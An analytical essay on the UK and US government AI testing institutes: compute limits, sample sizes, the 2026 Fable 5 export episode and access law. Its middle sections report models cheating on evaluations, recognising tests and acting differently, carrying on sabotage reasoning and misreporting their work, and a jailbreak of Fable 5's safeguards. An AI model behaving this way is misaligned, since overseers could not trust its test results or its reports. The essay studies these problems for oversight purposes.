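The AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models by December 2025, and acknowledged then that it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. Its publication list up to that point names five tested models: the two from the joint reports of 2024 and three Claude models that it examined for misaligned behaviour in November 2025. The Trends Report then added pooled results for the others without naming them.

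AISI became more open about named models in 2026. Its list for the year includes tests of Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, and the incident report adds Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its charts of hacking scores also name older models, the earliest from 2022. AISI has not published comparable figures on biological or chemical weapons for any of the closed models. It has a security reason to withhold the test questions, but the Trends Report showed that it could publish scores without them.

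CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and about five reports were public: the two joint ones from 2024 and those on DeepSeek's 2025 models, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The exact share of evaluations made public is unclear because CAISI has not explained what it counts as one evaluation, and the first DeepSeek report alone covered seven models. Every report CAISI published on its own was about Chinese models that anyone could download.

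That pattern continued after June, when the administration reportedly stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. CAISI finished its work on GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026), and the joint report on Kimi K3 followed six days later. The reported halt evidently still allowed assessments of Chinese models. These reports have also become the public's main source for CAISI's results on American models, because CAISI had to test Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 to show how far behind the Chinese models were.

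## How far a test result can be trusted

A model can score low in a government test for several reasons besides a lack of ability, and measurements from 2025 and 2026 show how large the effects can be. Testers can also overstate the danger, most easily when nobody defends the practice network.

### Too little computing

With AISI's usual limit of 2.5 million tokens per hacking puzzle, its tests miss much of what new models can do. When testers raised the limit to 50 million tokens for AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to 14. The 14 hours is an extrapolation, because AISI's longest puzzle takes an expert 12 hours, but the direction is not in doubt. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI produced with Irregular, a company that also builds hacking tests, reports that about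 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Tasks that take a person longer also take a model more computing, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. No model finished The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, with a limit below 30 million tokens. Newer models also gain more from a higher limit. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend line was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which would shorten the doubling time by more than a third.

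A test result also depends on the software around the model. Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, ranked models by letting each one issue commands with no supporting tools. Adding a cheap piece of software erased the ranking, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Attackers would add such tools themselves, so a ranking of bare models is a poor guide to what they could do.

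AISI's remedy is to test each model at several computing limits and see whether the score is still rising at the highest one. If it is, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Extra computing did not help on a health benchmark, where every model stopped improving within the usual limit. On hacking tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, so each further gain takes twice as many additional tokens as the one before. AISI is trying to predict the results of large-budget runs from smaller ones.

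### Too few attempts

Suppose a model fails a task in all 10 attempts. If its true success rate is p, it fails any one attempt with probability 1 − p, and it fails n independent attempts with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that the data still allow, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a run of failures only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

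If an attack fails in all 10 test attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 26%. If it fails in all 100, the limit is about 3%. At a 26% success rate, an attacker who could keep trying would need about four attempts on average to succeed, so ten failures are weak evidence of safety.

The table also shows the estimated cost of the attempts for 70 puzzles, the number AISI used to test the Chinese models. The estimate assumes $10 per attempt, the average AISI reported for runs of up to 50 million tokens.

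| Attempts per task, all failed | Highest true success rate (95% confidence) | Cost for 70 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | $3,500 |
| 10 | 26% | $7,000 |
| 30 | 10% | $21,000 |
| 100 | 3% | $70,000 |
| 300 | 1% | $210,000 |

AISI can afford 100 attempts per task more easily than CAISI. If CAISI divided its $15 million as the Institute for Progress's cost model assumes, it would have about $1 million a year for computing. Testing one model on the hacking puzzles would cost 7% of that, unless the developer let CAISI use the model for free.

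Time limits the number of long simulated attacks testers can run more than money does. The fastest successful run on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, took 5 hours 18 minutes, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A hundred runs at that speed, one after another, would take 22 days. AISI had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week. Testers can run attempts in parallel only if they have enough copies of the network and the AI company will serve that many queries at once.

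The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. In practice they share a prompt, a set of tools and any mistakes in the set-up, and a faulty test can produce 100 failures as easily as 10. The 3% limit therefore applies only to the set-up the testers used, and attempts with a better one might often succeed.

Small samples also make it hard to tell whether a model has improved. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that no model solved AISI's Cooling Tower range in any of its 10 attempts until a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview solved it in 3 of 10. If the old and new versions were equally good and three of their 20 attempts succeeded, all three successes would come from the new version about one time in ten. The new version is probably better, but ten attempts with each are too few to be sure.

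### Models that cheat

Cheating usually inflates a score, but correcting for it can make the score too low. METR (2026) tried to measure the length of the software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of the cheating runs | Estimated task length | 95% range |
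|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

The first row uses METR's standard method, which counts shortcuts as failures. A model that takes a shortcut may also be able to do the task honestly, so 11 hours could be too low. Leaving out the runs with shortcuts removes the data on several of the longest tasks. METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust.

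In late 2025, CAISI searched its old test records for cheating. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it. In CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, a hacking test, at least 4.8% of records contained a success that came from cheating. Models overloaded and crashed the target server when the task was to exploit a particular flaw. On two other benchmarks, the rates were 0.3% or lower.

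In July 2026, AISI reported much higher cheating rates than CAISI had. Across the five models AISI examined, the share of hacking runs in which a model tried to cheat ranged from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The higher rates do not show that models got worse, because AISI counted every attempt and CAISI counted only those that produced a correct answer. AISI found no link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and attributed the differences between models largely to how companies train them.

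Testers cannot rely on the model to report its own cheating. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Reading their reasoning was not enough either, because in 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases the reasoning showed no sign of an unauthorised action.

Hamin and Edelman recommend searching the records with AI tools, closing loopholes, stating the rules in the prompt, and agreeing on which tools each benchmark allows. Such restrictions can change scores a good deal. NIST reports that models' performance fell by about 15% when the testing company Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks the company was using. AISI has people review the transcripts behind every capability result it publishes, and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated those results. It warns that evaluators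 under pressure to move quickly may not have time for such reviews.

### Models that recognise a test

In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (April 2026), AISI placed four Claude models in 297 scenarios as research assistants inside an AI company. None of them started any sabotage. If each scenario counts as one attempt, the formula above puts a model's true rate of sabotage below about 1%, provided it behaves the same way in real use. But all four could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when AISI asked them to. More attempts would not solve this problem, because the models could recognise those too.

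*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research group LASR Labs and AISI, asked 12 models which of 746 records came from tests and which from real use. A model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

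A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted. Signs inside the model are stronger evidence that it does. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a study of Claude that found internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems on a common coding benchmark and in under 1% of real conversations.

It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. If suspicion caused that difference, simulated tests make models look safer than they are. But models may suspect a test more readily when the danger is obvious, and obvious dangers are easier to avoid. Suspicion also does not always lead to caution. In one episode, a model guessed it was in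 a test, decided the testers probably wanted the dangerous action, and carried it out.

Testers can use the software from Li and colleagues to measure how easily models recognise a given test, then rewrite the most obvious tests. If a company gives them access to the model's internals, they can also suppress the signals linked to recognising a test and see whether the model's behaviour changes, as several research teams have found it does. Companies can also monitor the model in real work. The most worrying behaviour of Mythos Preview appeared only when Anthropic monitored its use inside the company, as the Institute for Security and Technology points out. A government institute cannot do that from outside, and the AI Security Institute acknowledges that its tests might miss a model that attempts sabotage only when it is confident of success.

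### Tasks unlike real attacks

AISI's simulated attacks measure what a model can do alone, whereas criminals can steer it, correct its mistakes and take over when it gets stuck. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), early users of Mythos and GPT-5.5 found that the results still depended on skilled people directing the model. That is reassuring about unskilled attackers, but a model that fails alone may still make an expert much more dangerous.

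A practice network without defenders, such as The Last Ones, can overstate how well a model would do against a real target. A real security team might notice the first careless step and cut the attacker off. A model that completes all 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts may therefore fail almost every time against a well-run company, but the test doesn't measure this.

AISI has begun to build more realistic tests. Zero Energy, which it designed in consultation with the NCSC, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. By the same formula, applied to successes instead of failures, its true success rate on this network is probably at least 78% (0.05^(1/12)).

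The result resolves some of the doubts about The Last Ones, but not all. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

Two tests have included working defences. Booz Allen's ranking covered an intrusion into a defended company network, which the firm scored from the network's logs. The Next Web reported that only Claude Mythos reached full control. The AI Security Institute tested several models against a copy of its computing platform that had the same detection systems, and every model found flaws worth fixing. A copy of a real system is probably the best test available, because nobody designed its weaknesses for a model to find.

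### An outside check on Claude Mythos

The alarm over Claude Mythos in spring 2026 is a good case for comparing official results with an independent assessment. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and distinguished finding software flaws from exploiting known ones, which means building attacks that use them. Anthropic had claimed both skills together.

On exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. The released version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5 months. People who called the two models equal were often looking at an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or at benchmarks where both scored near the maximum.

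The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. The number of publicly recorded serious flaws at 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in credits for finding flaws with its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

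Epoch AI concluded that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, though Mythos raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), Cisco's chief security officer, Anthony Grieco, said Mythos helped experienced staff reduce false alarms, and another person said it found more with simpler instructions than earlier models had needed.

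The official results agree with Epoch AI's on exploitation. AISI called Mythos Preview a step up, and in CAISI's July figures it was well ahead of GPT-5.5 at turning known flaws into attacks. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Epoch AI's index includes AISI's puzzles and ranges, and the ranges account for some of the largest gains.

Neither institute has settled how well models can find flaws. CAISI describes the flaw to the model before its exploitation test. UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview could "discover and exploit vulnerabilities autonomously", but AISI had built the networks to be vulnerable. Given that evidence, AISI was right to be cautious about defended systems, and it did not claim that the completed attack proved Mythos could break into any company.

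### What a government test adds

The Institute for Progress, which wants a much larger CAISI, concedes that AI companies already excel at testing general ability. It therefore assigned few staff to that work in its cost estimates, but thinks CAISI should still repeat some tests as an independent check. Unlike an institute, a company has a financial interest in a result that lets it launch on time, though an institute's staff may have ties to the industry and its ministers may have their own preferences.

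Even when a government tester is independent of the company whose model it tests, there may be no one checking the government's own work. In the Federation of American Scientists article on Trump's June 2026 order, Mingyan Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, check the NSA's secret hacking benchmark. These centres do not depend on the developers for money and already have secure facilities.

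Companies would find governments' secret knowledge the hardest advantage to copy. A developer can ask outside biologists whether a model's answer is correct, but it generally cannot compare the answer with classified weapons research. Governments also know how hostile states have attacked real networks, and the NCSC could draw on such knowledge when it advised AISI on Zero Energy. The public cannot judge how much this knowledge improves the test results, because the most sensitive findings stay secret.

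Developers publish scores that look alike but measure different things. OpenAI reports whether a model solves each of its simulated networks at least once in 16 attempts, while AISI usually reports the average success rate of a single attempt. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would pass OpenAI's test 81% of the time (1 − 0.9^16). AISI can compare rival companies' models by giving them the same tasks with the same limits, as it did when it measured cheating by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Private evaluators can do this too, if enough companies give them access.

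A sceptic would say the institutes mostly repeat the developer's work on the developer's terms. The developer chooses which version of a model to share, when to share it, and how much of the model's reasoning the testers can read. AISI had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of part of its cheating study because it lacked full access to their reasoning. OpenAI has 15 simulated networks, whereas AISI had two in spring 2026. If both sides use similar tests on the same model and reach similar conclusions, the government has paid for a result the developer already had.

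The terms can also cover what a tester may publish. The institutes' contracts are private, but METR described its own terms for testing GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says it did not change its conclusions and that the staff checked only for confidential information, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on private data. METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight. When cheating spoiled its own measurement, METR judged the model's ability partly from scores OpenAI had supplied.

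The sceptics are largely right about general ability, where the institutes add little more than a second opinion. They are wrong about safeguards, because AISI has found ways past them that the companies' own testers missed. AISI has also published results unflattering to a company it depends on for access. In the April tests, when Mythos Preview's record already contained reasoning about sabotage and the model carried on with it, it presented its work misleadingly in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for two earlier Claude models.

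The sceptical case is harder to answer for CAISI. It has not published its own report on an unreleased American model since the joint reports of 2024, so outsiders cannot compare its findings with the developer's or tell whether it has ever disagreed with a developer.

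## What governments did with the findings

A secret finding can still matter if the officials who receive it act on it. Three times between April and July 2026, the US government had to decide what to do about new American models with strong hacking skills. CAISI tested models from each episode at some stage, and enough is now public to judge roughly whether its results reached the people who decided.

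### Mythos Preview reaches Washington

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, according to The Star, and its findings came out six days after the announcement.

According to the Institute for Progress, the White House hastily formed a task force of several agencies in the days after the release, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to a meeting at short notice. Weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), whose job is to defend systems such as power and water supplies, still did not have Mythos, so it could not see for itself what the model would find in the software those systems run on. Trump's order of 2 June made CISA one of the three agencies responsible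 for the secret hacking benchmark, though CISA may have had the model by then.

The Treasury's involvement had lasting effects. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took his worries about banks to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who helped reopen contact with Anthropic after its dispute with the Pentagon. Bessent had no formal responsibility for testing AI, but by June he was the official a worried company called.

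### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

On 9 June, Anthropic released two more models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, AISI, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. A person close to Anthropic said the government had also approved the release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

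Three days later the US government forced both models off the market. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had got Fable 5 to point out some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon reported this to Bessent. In a series of tense calls on 12 June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the trick was simple and that other public models could do the same. Fortune (2026) reported that officials were unmoved. Soon after 5 pm, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Amodei a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model.

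The licence rule also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, and, as written, it covered AISI's testers in London. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the rule unprecedented. The Commerce Department had long advised companies that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

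Officials gave different reasons for the export limits on Anthropic. Lutnick wrote of the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had already reached Mythos. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier because Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the organisation was a global telecoms company and that Anthropic had withdrawn its access without being threatened. Testers can't settle these suspicions, which depend on intelligence and the company's customer records.

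The institutes could have settled the argument over Amazon's jailbreak by measuring its uplift, or how much it gave an attacker beyond what other models already offered. Anthropic ran that comparison itself and reported that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. All eight models it tried, even the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. Officials still had some reason to worry, because safeguards were all that separated Fable 5 from a model that Anthropic gave only to selected partners, and a jailbreak that exposes minor flaws might be a step towards a more effective one.

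CAISI was well placed to run that comparison independently, as it had tested American and Chinese models side by side on hacking tasks. Officials relied instead on a check by the National Security Agency. A senior White House official told Politico that the agency had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered, an entertainment site that summarised the article. That would show that the trick worked, but it is unknown whether the agency also tried it on other models, and Anthropic's objection depended on how other models responded.

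### How access came back

On Monday 15 June, staff from CAISI and the national cyber director's office held talks with Anthropic's engineers, and Lutnick joined by phone from the G7 summit in France. The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution* reported that the Commerce Department was willing to restore Fable 5 if Anthropic dealt with the jailbreak. The two sides still disagreed about whether there was a problem to fix.

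Anthropic did not concede the argument, but it trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The change meant that Fable 5 would also refuse more harmless coding requests. CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

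On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations, and Anthropic's foreign staff, use Mythos 5 without a licence. He wrote that Anthropic had made significant progress and that appropriate safeguards were in place, but kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He ended the restrictions on Fable 5 on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day, 19 days after losing it.

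For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, Anthropic also promised to give "designated government partners" earlier access to the model and its safeguards, lend them engineers during the tests, and supply computing for government research. CAISI has perhaps $1 million a year for computing, so the extra computing would help it a lot if it is one of the partners.

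### GPT-5.6 waits two weeks

A source told Axios that OpenAI had been discussing its next model with the administration since before Anthropic's models went offline. On 25 June it emerged that officials had asked OpenAI to limit the launch. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Officials had already seen a preview of the model's capabilities, but no report connects their request to a particular test result.

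CAISI then did further testing, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer CAISI's questions. On 7 July, Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) that OpenAI had a "green light", and OpenAI announced that night that it would release the model to everyone on 9 July. Reuters repeated the report in *OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports* (2026) but could not immediately verify it.

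A White House official disputed this description, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. This is legally correct, because Trump's June order rules out compulsory licensing. But it is hard to reconcile with Altman's memo, and OpenAI received the request less than two weeks after Lutnick's letter to its main competitor.

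### Was CAISI peripheral?

In July, Transformer concluded that CAISI had been only "peripherally involved" in the decisions on both companies' models. The article argues for a stronger CAISI, and Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, so the claim needs checking against the sequence of events.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who acted | CAISI's known part |
|---|---|---|---|
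| 9 June | Release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic, reportedly with government approval | Seems to have tested the model around this time |
| 12 June | Licence rule, which took both models offline | Lutnick, after calls involving Bessent and the cyber director, Sean Cairncross | A reported briefing for its director, Chris Fall |
| 25–26 June | Limited launch of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the request of Cairncross's office and one other | Unclear |
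| 26 June | Return of Mythos 5 to approved organisations | Lutnick | Had been in technical talks since 15 June |
| 30 June | End of the restrictions on Fable 5 | Commerce Department | Had tested the old and new safeguards |
| 7 July | General release of GPT-5.6 announced for 9 July | OpenAI, after a reported go-ahead | Had carried out the additional tests |

Transformer is right about the decision of 12 June. It lists the officials who, according to Politico, took part in the discussions: Cairncross, Bessent, Lutnick, the under secretary for export controls and three White House aides. Nobody on the list came from CAISI, although it belongs to the department that issued the order. Fall's technical meetings began after the weekend, when the models were already offline.

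CAISI tested the repaired safeguards before the Fable 5 restrictions ended, and tested GPT-5.6 before its general release. Both companies were waiting on these technical steps. But Transformer reports that Bessent and Wiles pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, so CAISI may have supplied a technical reason for something senior officials already wanted. A bad result that delayed a release those officials favoured would be clearer evidence of CAISI's influence, but no such case is public.

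In June, a company's report also outweighed the government's earlier tests. If the person close to Anthropic was right, the government examined Fable 5, approved it, and reversed itself within three days because of a report from Amazon. The reversal doesn't necessarily mean officials thought little of CAISI, because a test before launch covers only the tricks that testers thought of, and a new trick is new information. Officials should then have quickly checked how much the new trick mattered, but CAISI seems to have joined that work only after Lutnick had signed the letter.

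### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June, the day Fable 5 came out, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes this as a pause while the government carried out Trump's June order. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, cites reports in its newsletter *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* that some officials had a broader motive and wanted the traditional security agencies to take charge of AI work related to national security.

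The halt in CAISI's research publications fits a lasting shift of authority towards the security agencies and the White House better than a pause for the order. A pause should have ended in August, when the White House finished its testing framework. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, still described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research.

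Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser (Budd, 2026). Lutnick had reportedly invited both officials to help manage the centre. Budd argued that open findings help later researchers, that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had let American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models, and that the NSA and CAISI would achieve more together. He supported the administration's security aims and asked only that it allow publication "to the extent possible".

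CAISI has only partly resumed publishing. It released reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, after the halt, and NIST still lists the first on the renamed centre's page. The centre has also published papers on testing methods, so the Associated Press's description is too sweeping. It is unknown whether Budd's letter had any effect, but the exception for Chinese models fits his argument about China. CAISI has still not published anything of its own on an unreleased American model.

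The June decisions show the problem with this secrecy. The only public account of CAISI's verdict on Fable 5's safeguards comes from Anthropic, which had just lost a product for 19 days and had a strong incentive to report good news. It is fair to keep the details of a safeguard test secret because attackers could use them, but that does not explain why CAISI could not confirm in a sentence what it had tested, for how long, and whether it agreed with the company's summary.

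### Where AISI's results go

In May 2026, AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also advising the prime minister, Keir Starmer, so she could explain test results to him without going through a minister. Such a link is weak because it depends on one person and on the prime minister's willingness to listen. Andy Burnham has since replaced Starmer, but AISI's move to the Cabinet Office keeps it near the centre of government.

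AISI's findings reach the security services through the NCSC, part of GCHQ, which can warn organisations when models gain a dangerous skill. Because AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, outsiders cannot tell whether a test result led to a warning.

The best-documented use of AISI's findings is by the companies, which fix flaws that its red team reports. "They actually strengthen their system with us," Xander Davies, who leads the team, told the Times.

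Ministerial decisions that resulted from the findings are much harder to identify. The Times's long account of the institute describes its tests, staff and links to the security agencies, but names no government decision that AISI's findings changed. Transformer credits AISI with feeding into regulation but gives no example. The clearest political effect in either article came more from AISI's example than from its results. Leung met government leaders in Australia in 2025, and Australia opened its own AI security centre the next year. Olivia Shen of the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, who helped organise the visit, called the British institute a template for others.

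### Money, standing and the decision Britain never faced

Resources are the obvious explanation for the difference between the two institutes. AISI has far more money than CAISI and, by Transformer's count, more than three times the staff. That helps it find more flaws, and regular findings give officials a reason to consult it.

CAISI's absence from the discussion on 12 June explains what happened better than its budget does. It apparently had enough staff to test Fable 5 before or soon after its launch, and later to test the repaired safeguards and GPT-5.6. A budget of $84 million would not by itself have put CAISI on the calls, but one technical adviser whom Bessent trusted might have got the comparison with other models done before the letter went out.

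Political standing explains more. Senior officials already knew some of AISI's people, through Beaumont's years at GCHQ and Leung's post in Downing Street. CAISI kept changing directors and was not the only body that could claim an advisory role. The NSA could offer findings with the authority of an intelligence agency. Axios reported in June that Bessent and Cairncross were in conflict over which of them should lead the response to AI. Size and political standing also affect each other, because a small centre finds it harder to build a reputation and a centre without influence finds it harder to recruit.

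The plan to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House will partly test whether the centre's problem was a lack of standing. If it was, the centre should have more say in the next dispute, even though its budget has barely changed. But it might also become less independent, because testers who report informally to the officials making the decision may find it harder to bring them a result they don't want.

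The comparison may flatter Britain. AISI has never had its advice ignored in a crisis like that of 12 June because British ministers have never faced such a decision. Anthropic and OpenAI are American, and Lutnick could cut off British users' access to Fable 5 without consulting the British government. If Anthropic were British, Britain's finance minister and intelligence agencies might have pushed AISI aside just as quickly. London-based Google DeepMind is a partial exception, but its parent is American and ministers have not had to choose between one of its launches and AISI's findings in any public dispute.

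The objection is sound about stopping a model, but governments can use test results in other ways. Ministers can decide whether civil servants may use a model, how much to spend on defending hospitals, and what to tell banks about a new kind of attack, wherever the developer is based. Evidence that AISI had changed one of those decisions would be the best answer to the sceptic. The closest thing to a public test of AISI's standing was the September dispute over access. Kanishka Narayan's lobbying suggests that the government valued AISI enough to make a diplomatic effort for it, but the dispute was over whether AISI would get the models and did not concern its findings.

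## Voluntary access or legal powers

Kanishka Narayan's lobbying restored AISI's access in October 2026, but the institute gained no right of access to the next model. In Britain and the United States, the developer still decides whether a government tester sees an unreleased model. Supporters of this system think companies share more with a body that cannot punish them. Critics say a company, or its government, can stop the sharing at any time. Current proposals range from writing the institutes into law with no new powers to letting a minister halt a model's development.

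### The case for staying voluntary

American pilots report their own mistakes to NASA because NASA, unlike the aviation regulator, cannot fine them or take away their licences. Similarly, an AI company that has found a weakness in its safeguards has less to lose by showing it to an adviser than to an official who might use it as evidence. Anthropic gave staff at METR, a private evaluator with no legal power over the company, internal tools and free access to its employees. This fits the argument, but it is weak evidence because there is little experience of a regulator demanding the same.

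Voluntary terms are also quicker to change. The FRONTIER Act, the most detailed proposal in Congress, would give officials 180 days to write the basic rules. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking task a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that pace, models could complete tasks about 2.4 times as long by the end of the 180 days. The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and officials could raise that number but not lower it. If a developer built a dangerous model with less computing, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it. An institute and a willing company could agree to test it the same week.

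Enforcing a law would also take investigators and lawyers. CAISI has a few dozen people, and its opponents in court would be some of the richest companies in the world.

British ministers also worry that companies could respond to a law by leaving. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC in December that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*.

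### The case for legal powers

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly withheld models from AISI because the White House asked them to. Their promise to give AISI access was not legally binding, so it gave them no ground for refusing the request.

A British law might not have secured access to the models either. Parliament can set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners, and a company facing conflicting demands from two governments could launch later in the smaller market. Still, the law would have given ministers something to bargain with. An American law would be much harder to avoid, because OpenAI, Anthropic and most of their rivals are American.

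Under voluntary access, companies also choose which model version is tested and when, and they can stay out, as Meta had done with CAISI until at least late June. Voluntary testing therefore reveals most about the companies that are willing to be tested, which may have the least to hide. If testers find a serious flaw the day before a launch, the company can launch anyway. No company is publicly known to have ignored such a finding, but most findings are secret, so a case could easily have gone unnoticed.

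American officials already have some legal power over AI models, and they used it in June. Howard Lutnick's export rule took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in one evening, under a law that Congress had not written with AI models in mind. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Without a frontier AI law, American companies may face more decisions like these, with no published criteria and no clear way to appeal.

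The argument about candour still holds, but it supports less than its advocates want. Pilots can confide in NASA while a separate regulator keeps the power to ground aircraft, so the need for candour is a good reason to keep the testers apart from whoever enforces the rules but a weak reason to have no rules.

### Bills that keep testing voluntary

The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI into law for five years and leave companies free to refuse it. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would give the centre no power to regulate, make rules or enforce them. The bill would also rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

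CAISI's standing inside the government would improve more than its access to models. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process it convened on AI policy, and the director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. Nobody from CAISI appears on the list of officials who discussed Fable 5 on 12 June, so this clause might have changed that episode more than extra money. The director could also publish any evaluation, a power the administration reportedly removed in June. The centre could hire up to 15 experts at salaries up to the vice president's, roughly $290,000, and exchange staff and information with institutes such as AISI.

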